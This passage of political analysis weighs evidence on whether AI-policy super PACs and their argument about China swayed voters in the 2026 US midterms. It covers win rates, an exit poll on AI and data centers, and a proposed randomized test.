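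Win rates are no better as evidence, because a super PAC can raise its rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose strategy Leading the Future copied. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

It is also unclear how many voters heard the China argument from these groups. A super PAC formed to influence AI policy doesn't have to mention AI in its advertisements, and the Kansas advertisement attacked Democrats. Voters had other reasons to think about AI, including electricity bills and the data center measures on many local ballots. Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

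In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits anxiety about AI and technology for the Democratic victories. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll can't settle the disagreement, because it combined AI with data centers and because people often name more reasons for a vote than actually influenced them. It also doesn't distinguish voters who feared a runaway model from those who feared China.

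To isolate the effect of the China argument, a campaign would have to divide voters into three groups at random. It would show the argument to the first group, a different AI advertisement to the second and no AI advertisement to the third, then compare how the groups voted.
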